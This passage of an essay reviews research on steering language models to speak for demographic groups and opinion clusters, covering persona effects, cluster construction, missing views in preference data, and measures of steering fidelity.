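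The average effect of profiles on instruction-tuned models was close to zero, but the direction of the effect differed between groups. Profiles moved these models closer to White raters, men, and people with a high-school or college education, and further from Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, which fits the results for race better than those for education. The match with Black raters fell most, by 0.033, so telling a model to answer as a Black person made it match Black people less well than giving it no profile.

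The harm was mostly in offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. The drop for Black women is equivalent to about a third of a step on the five-point scale. No minority profile did any harm on politeness.

We can see why profiles fail by comparing how much a group differs from the average rater with how much its profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' responses. Both figures are on a scale from 0 to 1.

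| Group and task | Real difference from the average rater | Change caused by the profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters, invented one for women and reversed one for Asian raters.

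A profile can also raise the score for reasons unrelated to the group. Without a profile, the models rated the emails 0.38 for politeness on average, while people rated them 0.58. Most profiles raised the ratings, which improved the match with almost anyone, but only five of the 11 moved them in the direction the group really differs.

The Reddit comment about men legislating over women's bodies shows several of these errors at once. Men and women gave it the same average rating, 0.375, but Llama 3.1 70B gave it an average of about 0.36 when told to answer as a man and 0.05 when told to answer as a woman. When answering as a woman, the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", although the women who rated the comment used both ends of the scale. The score for women still rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because without a profile the model had rated the comment as far more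 offensive than the women had.

The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models suggests that instruction tuning causes the uneven effects, but it doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible. This isn't a reason to prefer base models, because the instruction-tuned models were 0.077 ahead without profiles, and profiles improved the base models by an average of only 0.014. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from the profiles than smaller ones.

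### Treating politics as more decisive than it is

One question in the US General Social Survey is whether it is much better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the home and family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) simulated respondents with four chat models in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. On confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation for people and up to 67% for a model. In each of seven political categories, between 13% and 24% of real respondents have a great deal of confidence in banks, so the actual political divide is small.

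The models were two versions of Claude and two of Llama, and the prompts gave each respondent's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. When asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed in their answers by less than 5 percentage points, but simulated respondents differed by 74.

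Such errors could mislead anyone who uses simulated people to choose which group to target. When Chen and colleagues looked for the group with the most extreme view on each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the wrong one in half of the US cases and 72% of the international ones. The larger models were no better, and Sonnet exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

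The figures for gender roles and banks are extreme cases. In the US data, the median excess over the human figure was between 3 and 10 percentage points, and small samples could explain some of that. Eta-squared also requires answers that form a scale, which only three of the ten US questions have. On a measure that covers all ten, Sonnet clearly exaggerated the influence of demographics in 22 of 40 combinations of question and attribute.

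Some of the excess may also come from asking for a single answer per person, because a set of such answers can't both be the best guess about each person and represent the groups accurately. Chen and colleagues told the models to predict how "this specific person" would answer. On the street closure, a model that follows this instruction well should behave like Model C, since answering "in favour" for every older person and "against" for every younger one produces the fewest mistakes. A model that drew its answers at random in the right proportions would represent both groups accurately, but it would be wrong about 48 of the 100 people on average instead of 40.

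This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models were not good at guessing. A lookup table that gives each person the most common answer among people with the same attributes was right 58.9% of the time on the US questions, and the best model only matched it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and no model exceeded 28%. Sonnet's median excess was also about 10 points when the researchers asked it for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer.

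### How flattening and exaggeration can occur together

Many researchers have reported the opposite problem, that simulated people are too alike. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because eta-squared rises if the groups move apart or if the people within each group become more similar.

Suppose two groups answer a question on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.2 and 2.8. If the variance within each group is 1, which is plausible for people, group membership explains about 4% of the variation. Now suppose a model keeps both averages, but 80% of its answers for each group are 3, and the rest are 4 for the first group and 2 for the second. The variance within each group falls to 0.16, and group membership explains 20% of the variation. Flattening within groups is therefore one cause of over-determination.

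Flattening between groups is a separate problem, in which the simulated groups are too similar to each other. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the same model can make groups too similar or too different, depending on how one writes the personas. They measured how far each country's distribution of answers is from the average of all the countries, then divided the figure for simulated people by the figure for real people. At 100%, countries differ as much in the simulation as in reality. A lower result indicates flattening, and a higher one indicates what the researchers call caricature.

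One study tested four open-weight models on six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries, and on a 50-item personality questionnaire in three countries. Each combination of model and persona method produced 300 simulated people per country.

| Persona method | Differences between countries, as a share of the real differences |
| --- | --- |
| States only the country where the person was born and lives | 184–501% |
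| Expands a one-line description into a profile and assigns it to a country | 44–99% |
| Lists many demographic, personality, belief and lifestyle attributes | 14–59% |

On the values questions, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B went from 439% with the country-only persona to 27% with the most detailed one.

The difference between the prompts probably explains much of this. If a prompt mentions only Kenya, all 300 simulated Kenyans receive the same prompt, so their answers can differ only by chance. They tend to cluster on whatever answer the model associates with Kenya, far from the cluster for Germany. A detailed profile gives the model many other attributes to respond to, so nationality has less influence. But Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the flattening in the third row is partly a product of their design. They drew the attributes from the same list for every country, so a simulated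 Kenyan was as likely as a simulated German to hold any given belief.

The most detailed method usually matched each country's answers best, but it also flattened the differences between countries the most. A developer who checked only each country's accuracy would therefore tend to choose the method that preserves those differences least. Chae and colleagues' ratio can also mislead, because it stays the same if two countries swap positions and would give Model A a perfect score.

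The Korean personas in Jang and colleagues' study show both kinds of flattening. On the environment and growth, the simulated age groups differed less from each other than the real ones did, and members of each group agreed more. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) likewise reports that demographic attributes explained very little of the variation in simulated people's answers to moral questions. One hypothesis that fits these results is that models exaggerate a group's views when there is a well-known stereotype about them, such as conservatives' views on gender roles, and otherwise mostly repeat their default answers.

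### Identities that a model encodes but hardly uses

A model may give similar answers for every group because it has no information about how the groups differ, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* tries to distinguish these explanations by examining the internals of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight base model. The paper covers 169 groups defined by two attributes each, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29.

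For every pair of groups defined by the same kinds of attributes, such as age and party, the study measures how far apart their answers are in Pew's surveys. It then gives the model a prompt naming each group and measures the distance between the resulting activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. If groups that answer alike in the surveys also have similar activations, the model encodes something about who agrees with whom. At the network locations where the two sets of distances correlated most strongly, the correlation was about 0.6 for combinations of age and party and of education and income, even after correcting for having picked the best of more than 1,000 locations. It was only 0.2 to 0.3 for combinations of race and religion.

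The model's answers barely reflect the identity given in the prompt. Replacing the whole identity changed the answers by less than 2% of their error. On one question, people aged 18–29 and 50–64 differ by 11 points, but the model's answers for the two groups differed by 1.7 points.

The study also copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another to see whether the model's answers would change accordingly. Of the six combinations of attributes, only race with political ideology showed a clear effect, and the model encodes that combination relatively poorly. The experiment tested only Mistral-7B, so we don't know whether larger or newer models make better use of what they encode.

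A simple formula that estimates opinions directly from one small part of the network came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. But an even simpler method did better than both. It averaged the other groups' real answers to the same question, regardless of which group the question was about. The information inside the network captures which groups generally resemble each other, but hardly helps to predict how they differ on a particular question.

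Reward models also respond little to demographic prompts. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested prompts for 180 demographic groups and found almost no statistically significant effects. Most of the models matched the groups better without the prompts.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, whose models responded far too strongly to political labels. The studies used different models, questions and ways of reading the answers, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

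### People who do not fit their label

Many people hold opinions that are unusual for their group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

An *incongruous persona* combines a demographic label with a view that is less common among people with that label, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. One study tested whether models could speak for such people. Seven models wrote statements that a given persona would agree with, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's view. The writing task should be easy, because the prompt includes that view.

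| Topic | Personas whose view fits the label | Incongruous personas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

"Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation" found that models were, on average, 9.7 percentage points less likely to express a persona's assigned view when that view was uncommon in the persona's demographic group. Asked to write for a conservative who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, for instance, a model might call for secure borders instead. Models with further training on human feedback followed the personas better overall, but wrote much less varied statements for each one.

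The study tested an earlier generation of models, and even among these the gap was not universal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the strongest model on this test, scored about 98% or more on race and gender with both kinds of persona. Its only large drop was on politics, from 100% to 83.5%.

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) approach the problem with training. They trained input vectors and small additions to three models on the answers of Pew respondents, then tested them on other respondents. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 40.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and by similar amounts for the other two. Chu and colleagues write that the gains were largest on politics and religion, but Llama's accuracy on religion fell from 19.2% to 18.5%. The trained version also had more context about each person than the version they compared it with. Their main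 results don't separate incongruous respondents from the rest, so they don't show whether the gap found in 2024 has closed.

Two other studies suggest that stereotypes still affect how newer models treat individuals, although neither measures steerability. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examined what 12 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, infer about invented users. All 12 made more unsupported inferences about users who fit a stereotype than about users who defied one (44.8% versus 37.0% on average). *The Chameleon's Limit* reports that a model sometimes refused to adopt a persona whose traits it treated as contradictory.

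### Would better data or training solve the problem?

The remedy could still be better data or training rather than a different definition of a perspective. In Occhipinti and colleagues' comparison, the harm to minority groups appeared only in models with a particular kind of training, so a different kind might avoid it. Suh and colleagues' method is promising because it trains a model on each group's whole distribution of answers, which penalizes it for doing what Model C does, portraying a group as unanimous when its members disagree.

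Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than training but is less reliable. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of writing a persona prompt on five models. Stereotyping fell and the models' opinions moved closer to people's when the prompt presented the attributes as an interview, or implied them with a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of stating them. But when Occhipinti and colleagues tried the interview format, the effect of a profile on instruction-tuned models worsened on average and was negative for all 16 groups.

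Adding detail doesn't reliably help either. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 open-ended questions to seven models and found that stating an occupation in one sentence produced most of the gain in the variety of opinions. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced the variety in three of the models. (This measures only how varied the opinions are, not whether real people hold them.)

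Training can also make flattening worse. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that as models got better at matching a culture, their answers consistently became substantially less diverse, because the models moved toward the majority's preferences. More data about people in general may not help much. *Readable, Faithful, Used* found that training a model on ten billion tokens (words or parts of words) of human behaviour hardly changed the accuracy of its answers for demographic groups. Better training can probably fix flattening only if it includes training on how opinions are distributed within each group.

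Ratings are scarcest for some of the groups that most need them. Occhipinti and colleagues had to exclude non-binary raters, Hispanic raters and those who hadn't finished high school, because there were too few of them. Nobody can train a model to match these groups' ratings, or check whether it does, without recruiting more raters from them.

With enough data, training could in principle correct all three errors in the description of a group. A perfectly trained model would put support for the street closure at 60% among older people and 40% among younger people. Outsiders could also still check the groups, which is the main advantage of using demographic ones. But if the model had to guess each person's view from their age, it would still be wrong about at least 40 of the 100 residents, on average.

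More labels would reduce this number, but probably not by much. On the US questions, Chen and colleagues also fitted a standard statistical model to real people's answers, using the same seven attributes they gave the language models. This model had no stereotypes from internet text, and it predicted other people's answers better than any of the language models did, but it was still wrong 38% of the time. A more sophisticated method might do somewhat better, but most of the remaining disagreement is probably between people with the same labels. Predicting whether Margaret favours the closure requires information about Margaret herself, such as her answers to related questions.

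## How opinion clusters misrepresent people

If we sort the same 100 residents by their view of the street closure instead of by age, one cluster contains the 50 supporters, 30 older and 20 younger. The other contains the 50 opponents, 20 older and 30 younger. A model that answers "in favour" for the first cluster and "against" for the second gives every resident's view correctly, including Margaret's.

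The council then asks whether residents want more bus services, and 90% of the older people and 20% of the younger people say yes. If views on the closure are unrelated to views on buses among people of the same age, 31 of the 50 people in the supporters' cluster want more buses (27 older and four younger), compared with 24 of the 50 in the opponents' cluster (18 older and six younger).

| Who answers | In favour of the closure | Want more buses |
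| --- | --- | --- |
| Older people | 60% | 90% |
| Younger people | 40% | 20% |
| Supporters' cluster | 100% | 62% |
| Opponents' cluster | 0% | 48% |

The older people's near-consensus doesn't show up in the clusters. Support for more buses differs by 70 percentage points between the age groups but only 14 between the clusters. Someone who guessed that every resident wanted more buses would be wrong 45 times. Knowing each person's cluster would reduce this to 43 mistakes, and knowing their age would reduce it to 15.

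Opinion clusters capture disagreement on the questions used to form them but may hide disagreement on others. Demographic groups have a similar weakness, since dividing people by age hides most of the disagreement about the closure. A grouping that works well for one question needs a separate check before using it for another.

### The choices behind a cluster

Using both questions to form two clusters does not solve the problem, because K-means still divides the residents by the closure. K-means is designed to minimise the total squared distance between people and the centre of their cluster. That total is 24.3 when the residents are divided by the closure and 24.5 when they are divided by buses. The closure gives the lower total only because it splits the residents 50–50, while buses split them 55–45. If the council had asked about buses twice, in slightly different words, K-means would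 have divided people by buses instead.

Four clusters would separate all four combinations of answers. But the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no question, so ten questions allow 1,024. The four clusters also wouldn't show that the disagreement about buses is mainly between generations, which a council planning bus routes would want to know.

Real surveys involve many more such choices, and Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) documents them unusually well. This typology sorts Americans into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions on political values, in a survey of 10,357 adults. Thirty questions allow more than a billion patterns of answers, so nine groups must leave most of them out. Pew tested different sets of questions and numbers of groups, looking for groups that fit the data well, were meaningful and were large enough to analyse. Pew acknowledges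 that an analyst's decisions can have a "dramatic impact" on the result, and that even the order of respondents in the file can matter. It also reports that the versions it tried had many features in common.

One of these decisions is how to measure the distance between two answers. On 12 questions with five-point scales, Pew moved the middle answer further from the answers on either side. As an invented example, suppose the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The answer that legal same-sex marriage is "somewhat good" for society stays one step from "very good", but its distance from "somewhat bad" grows from two steps to four. The clusters therefore depend more on which side people take and less on how strongly they take it.

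Pew also divided the answers to each question by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Two people who disagree on a yes-or-no question are then 2 units apart if the public is evenly split and 4.6 units apart if the split is 95–5, so unusual answers count for more. With the same scaling, grouping the 100 residents by closure is exactly as good as grouping them by buses, and which grouping K-means returns depends on the computer's arbitrary starting point.

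Pew's data had few missing answers, at most 198 for any question. Pew filled them in ten slightly different ways and clustered all ten versions together. A respondent who was a "Faith First Conservative" in seven versions and "No Apologies Right" in three had a 70% chance of being placed in the first group. The OpinionQA data have much larger gaps, so filling them repeatedly would probably move far more people between groups.

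Clusters also depend on which people are used to form them. Pew formed its groups using only registered voters and people who follow government at least some of the time, then assigned everyone else to the most similar group. According to Pew, less engaged people tend to have less common combinations of attitudes, and leaving them out sharpened the distinctions between the groups. This makes sense for a readable report on American politics but is awkward for a language model, because demographic labels already represent people with unusual combinations of opinions badly, and clusters were supposed to do better.

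Researchers can test how much each of these choices matters.

| Choice | A way to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Questions | Leave out one topic, form the clusters again, and test whether they predict answers on that topic |
| Number of clusters | Repeat the analysis with a few more and a few fewer |
| Distance | Repeat it with different codings of the same answers |
| Filled gaps | Fill the gaps several times and count the people who change cluster |
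| People | Draw new samples at random from the respondents and form the clusters again |
| Date | Ask the same people the same questions later |

Every test except the one on a left-out topic requires a way to compare two sets of clusters. A simple way is to count the pairs of people that both analyses treat alike, either by putting the two people together or by separating them. The 100 residents make 4,950 pairs, and the divisions by closure and by buses agree on 2,499 of them, or about 50%. We would expect the same from two unrelated even divisions, so a raw agreement score means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance. Li and colleagues report no comparison of this kind for their six clusters, so we don't know whether another sample of Americans would have produced the same ones.

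### How long opinion typologies last

Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2021) also divided the public into nine groups, but the 2026 edition uses none of the same names. Some of the groups look related, such as the "Progressive Left" of 2021 and the "Leftward Progressives" of 2026. It is harder to say whether the "Stressed Sideliners" became the "Tuned-Out Middle". Pew used 27 questions in 2021 and 30 in 2026, so the new names don't show that the public changed. Older editions are even harder to compare, because Pew used K-means and interviewed people by telephone (face to face in 1987) until 2017, and since 2021 it has used a related algorithm and mostly online interviews.

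Surveys about climate change offer a better test because researchers have repeated the same questions for years. In 2008 a team from Yale and George Mason universities used 36 measures of beliefs, involvement, policy preferences and behaviour to divide Americans into six segments, from "Alarmed" to "Dismissive". Morrison, Parton and Hine (2018), in *Increasing belief but issue fatigue*, put these questions to 1,927 Australians in 2011 and 2,503 in 2016. More segments generally fitted the data better. The researchers kept six, partly because policymakers would find a larger number impractical and partly to allow comparison with earlier work. They add that extra segments rarely differ much in substance.

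The study combined the answers from both years before identifying segments, so it can't show whether the 2016 answers alone would have produced the same six segments. It does show that opinions within a segment can change while its name stays the same.

| Segment | Say humans mostly cause climate change, 2011 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmed | 88% | 98% |
| Concerned | 69% | 88% |
| Cautious | 45% | 67% |
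| Disengaged | 18% | 41% |
| Doubtful | 5% | 18% |
| Dismissive | 2% | 2% |

Even a model that perfectly matched the answers of "Disengaged" Australians in 2011 would have been 23 percentage points off five years later.

The number of segments also varies between studies. According to Morrison and colleagues, German researchers who used mostly the same questions found five segments and no "Dismissive" one. An Australian study with a broader set of questions also found five. A British government department asked people in England about the environment in general and found seven. Countries may really differ, but the two Australian results can't both be the correct number of groups in Australia.

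Segments can change in size quickly. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2023), in *Global Warming's Six Americas, December 2022*, report that the "Alarmed" share of Americans fell from 33% to 26% in 15 months. But the "Disengaged" and "Dismissive" segments have stayed about the same size for a decade, according to George Mason University's *Global Warming's Six Americas*. Even when a segment's size is stable, the people in it may change. Morrison and colleagues describe an experiment in which high-school students answered the questions a few days before and after a 50-minute presentation on climate science. Afterwards 38% of them were in a more engaged segment and 13% in a less engaged one, so about half had changed segment within a week. Some of the 38% presumably learned something, but the 13% look more like noise, since the presentation was meant to increase engagement.

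People's underlying opinions may be much steadier than this suggests. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* analysed surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s that questioned the same people repeatedly. It found that opinions were surprisingly stable in many policy areas, among both more and less politically sophisticated people, and argued that earlier research had overstated how unstable the public's views are.

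People can change cluster even when their opinions barely change. If the boundary between two clusters is at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, someone who moves from 0.52 to 0.48 changes cluster, while someone who moves from 0.05 to 0.45 doesn't. Academics interviewed for Straight Arrow News' *Not red or blue* also warn that the boundaries of Pew's 2026 groups are fuzzy. One remedy is to let people belong partly to several types, so that a small change of opinion produces a small change in membership. *A Mixed-Membership Approach to the Assessment of Political Ideology from Survey Responses* (Gross and Manrique-Vallier, 2012) does this with survey answers. Partial membership doesn't help with the "Disengaged" Australians, because the segment itself had changed, and only new answers could have revealed that.

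### Views that nobody offered

All of these checks use answers to questions that somebody chose to ask. If the options leave out a view, its supporters have to choose something else, and no algorithm can recover what they would have said.

Developers run into this problem when they collect preferences about chatbots. They usually show people several model-written answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one.

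Suppose 60 of 100 users would prefer a religious reply, but every candidate answer is secular. The users can then choose only by other features, such as length and tone. A clustering algorithm may find one group that likes long replies and another that likes short ones. If taste in length is unrelated to religion, about 60% of each group will be people who wanted a religious reply, and the data will not show that users differed on this.

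To find out how much the usual candidates leave out, the researchers compared people with models on 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Most prompts came with answers that differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, either secular versus traditional values or individual autonomy versus economic and physical security. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among four answers: two from opposite ends of a dimension, a balanced one and a standard one from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also had 21 models answer the prompts freely and used GPT-4o to judge which values those answers expressed.

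In every country, a substantial number of people preferred each combination of values. In English, all 21 models gave answers that were almost exclusively secular and favoured autonomy. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as far in that direction as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. (The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and security-minded answers.)

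The 41% is a rough figure. Each person's score is based on about 14 prompts across both dimensions, while each model's is based on every prompt, so chance spreads out people's scores more than models' scores. But chance can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

The lean also affects which answers people get to choose from. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time on average, and at least one security-minded answer 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to write all four at once and make them represent diverse values, without naming any, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

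More varied candidates made it possible to teach models a wider range of preferences. The researchers tried to train two Llama models toward each end of both dimensions, using prompts from the PRISM dataset. With the original candidates, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the target values more strongly than the untrained ones only about as often as chance would predict. With varied candidates from a single model, they did so roughly 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the tests show what a model can learn from a set of candidates but not whether it has learned what a group of people wants.

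The same team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It suits research on opinion clusters better than most earlier data. The typical participant took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives an algorithm more data about each person. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidates, so researchers can see where they disagree. People explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, and researchers could use these explanations to separate participants who chose the same answer for different reasons.

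Even so, a language model writes the candidates. In the tests on everyday prompts, 40% of the varied sets contained no traditional answer, and a view the model doesn't generate will be missing from all of them. Wu and Bodhwani note that no later training or reweighting can restore an option that was never offered. Letting participants write their own answers would help more, but they would agree on wording less often and the data would be harder to cluster.

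### Sorting people by their beliefs

Grouping people into an opinion cluster can wrong them even when the cluster describes their answers accurately. They didn't choose to join, and most don't know the cluster exists. People who disagree with their political party can resign or campaign against its leaders, but they can leave a cluster only by answering differently, and they usually can't tell which answers put them there. When a chatbot speaks for the cluster, nobody has the standing to correct it on the cluster's behalf.

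Analysts also choose the labels, and people may not accept one like "Tuned-Out Middle". According to Pew Research Center's *The political typology illustrates gaps in political values* (2026), Hispanic, Black and Asian Republicans fall into Democratic-leaning groups more often than White Republicans do, mainly into "Order and Opportunity Left". A model that received only this label could easily give left-wing answers on behalf of people who vote Republican.

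Opinion clusters can act as proxies for race without anyone noticing. "Order and Opportunity Left" contains 35% of Black adults, 27% of Hispanic adults and 12% of White adults. If a developer decided that nine political personas were too many and dropped this one because its views are mixed, Black adults would be about three times as likely as White adults to lose the persona closest to their opinions, even though the developer never looked at race. The same could happen with cluster 5 in Li and colleagues' study, which is predominantly Black and Hispanic. An auditor can detect this only with data on people's race, so a developer who adopts opinion clusters still needs demographic data.

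Assigning someone to a cluster also requires asking about their beliefs or inferring them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs as a special category that organisations may process only on limited grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact, so a company can't avoid the rules by inferring a customer's politics instead of asking. Austrian Post, for example, used an algorithm to estimate people's affinity with political parties from social and demographic criteria. A man who hadn't consented sued because he was offended by the party it had linked him with.

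The average answers of a large cluster usually don't identify anyone, so the legal problem arises mainly when a system places a particular user in a cluster. Consent is harder to settle, because survey respondents can agree to this use of their answers, but the resulting persona also represents many like-minded people who never took part.

### Can members contest a cluster?

A defender of clusters can reply that analysts construct demographic categories too, using rules that the people being classified didn't choose. In Pew's tables, "White", "Black" and "Asian" include only people who report a single race and aren't Hispanic, while Hispanic people can be of any race. A Black Hispanic woman counts as Hispanic, not Black, and someone who reports being both Black and White appears in neither group. The figures for Asian adults represent only those who speak English.

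This reply weakens the objection about choice, but it doesn't make demographic groups and opinion clusters equivalent. The Black Hispanic woman has probably seen these demographic categories on official forms, and she can join other people in demanding different ones. Members of an opinion cluster could do the same only if somebody told them about the cluster.

Telling people which group they belong to is quite feasible. Pew Research Center offers an online quiz, using 24 of its 30 questions, that shows people their group, and George Mason University has a four-question version for its climate segments. But Pew's *About the Political Typology* (2026) warns that the quiz ignores how strongly people care about an issue. Someone who cares mainly about one or two issues may therefore be placed in a different group from people who agree with them on those issues. That person has good grounds to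 object, but the quiz gives them no way to do so.

Developers could instead show participants the descriptions of all the clusters, without names, and ask which one fits them best. With nine clusters, random guesses would match the algorithm's choice 11% of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that people recognise themselves, provided that the descriptions are equally flattering. Developers could also ask a random sample of each cluster's members to read and correct what the model says on their behalf. If their corrections conflict, the cluster probably includes people who disagree about something the questionnaire left out.

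## What a claim of steerability says

Whether a persona stands for an age group or an opinion cluster, it is useful only if a model can answer as those people do. A model is *steerable* toward a target if a given method of steering makes its answers match those of the target's human reference. But people also use the word for other claims, and evidence for one may tell us nothing about the rest:

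- *Responsiveness*: steering changes the model's answers.
- *Fidelity*: the steered answers match the human reference.
- *Specificity*: steering leaves alone whatever the target gives no reason to change.
- *Robustness*: the result holds when someone rewords the prompt or changes another detail that shouldn't matter.

Suppose we tell a model to answer as a Texan farmer. The model is responsive if its answers change, even if it only starts them with "howdy". It is faithful if its answers about water rights match those of Texan farmers. The steering isn't specific if it also makes the model worse at arithmetic, and it isn't robust if the match disappears when we change the wording to "a farmer from Texas".

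Wu and Bodhwani make fidelity the central criterion for steerable pluralism and don't count a change in output alone as success. This seems right, because to say that a model can be steered toward Texan farmers is to make a claim about the farmers as well as the model.

### Distance before and after steering

A simple measure of what steering achieves is the distance from the human reference before steering minus the distance after it:

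gain = TV(people, default) − TV(people, steered)

Suppose 70% of a group would answer "yes" to a question and 30% "no".

| Who answers | Yes | No | Distance from the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group | 70% | 30% | – |
| Model, default | 50% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Model, steered | 100% | 0% | 0.3 |

The gain is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The model moved in the right direction, since the group leans toward "yes", but it overshot and became less faithful. From this default, steering helps only if the share of "yes" answers ends up between 50% and 90%.

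Responsiveness is the distance between the default and the steered answers, here 0.5. The gain can't be larger than this, because a model can't get 0.2 closer to a group by moving only 0.1. But a model can move a long way without getting closer to the group, and a model whose default already matches the group doesn't need to move.

On the Korean question about the environment and growth, full personas brought GPT-6-sol 0.17 closer to people aged 19–29 and 0.04 closer to those aged 60 and over. The younger group gained more, but the steered model still represented it less well, remaining 0.32 from the younger group and 0.15 from the older one. A claim of steerability needs both the final distance and the gain, because the first measures how well a model represents a group and the second measures how well the steering procedure served that group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026)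 makes the same distinction.

### Why accuracy can reward misrepresentation

Many studies, including Li and colleagues' comparison of parties and clusters, instead score how often a model predicts each person's own answer. If the model says "yes" with probability q for every member of the 70–30 group, its expected accuracy is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

| Model's share of "yes" | Accuracy | Distance from the group |
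| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 58% | 0 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 |

Accuracy keeps rising until the model gives everyone the majority answer. The steering in the example therefore raised accuracy by 20 points while making the model less faithful. Correcting the misrepresentation would lower accuracy by 12 points.

As with the street closure, making the best guess about each person makes sense when predicting individuals but gives a misleading picture of the group.

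The −log penalty behind the value-profile study's "usable information" removes the conflict. Its average in this group is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. The lowest penalty comes at exactly the group's real share.

Training data can introduce the same error as the accuracy score. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* acknowledges that its training data leave out all disagreement within each group, so the resulting models reproduce a group's most common answers rather than its range of answers.

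### Reading off a model's answers

All these calculations assume that we know how the model's answers are distributed, but different ways of measuring that distribution give different results.

There are three ways to measure how a model distributes its answers to a multiple-choice question. One is to look at the *token probabilities*, the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on as its next word. Another is to collect *samples* by having the model answer many times. If each answer is a single letter drawn at random in proportion to the token probabilities, enough samples will reproduce those probabilities. The results can differ if the model writes something before it answers, or if one reply contains a series of answers. The third way is to ask the model for a *stated estimate*, such as "A: 40%, B: 60%".

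Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show how much a model's accuracy can depend on the way it expresses a distribution. They told a model the coin's probability of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the correct values, but it came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

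They then ran the comparison on opinions. Their benchmark combines 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 questions from international surveys and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. They steered five models toward groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a country, and measured the average total variation distance between the models' answers and each group's real answers.

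| How the researchers read off the distribution | Average distance from the group |
| --- | --- |
| Stated estimate | 0.226–0.291 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278–0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.455–0.550 |
| Same probability for every answer, no model | 0.363 |

GPT-4 was nearly the best model by its stated estimates (0.229) and the worst by its token probabilities (0.550), so it was either much better or much worse than a uniform guess, depending on the method. Token probabilities did badly partly because they were concentrated almost entirely on one or two answers. Spreading them out mathematically cut GPT-4's error to 0.273 but barely helped Llama 3 70B. Some of the error in the second row comes from the small number of sampled answers, since even 30 draws from a group's true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

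Steering with a group's real answers to five similar questions worked better than steering with a persona alone for every model except GPT-3.5. With only a persona, 25% of simulated Democrats said they were very likely to read a book, compared with 12% of real Democrats.

Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate the groups' answers on two of the datasets. People's estimates were 0.250 from the truth, and GPT-4's were 0.204. Doing better than people is a weak test here, because people are known to misjudge what supporters of the other party think.

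### What newer models show

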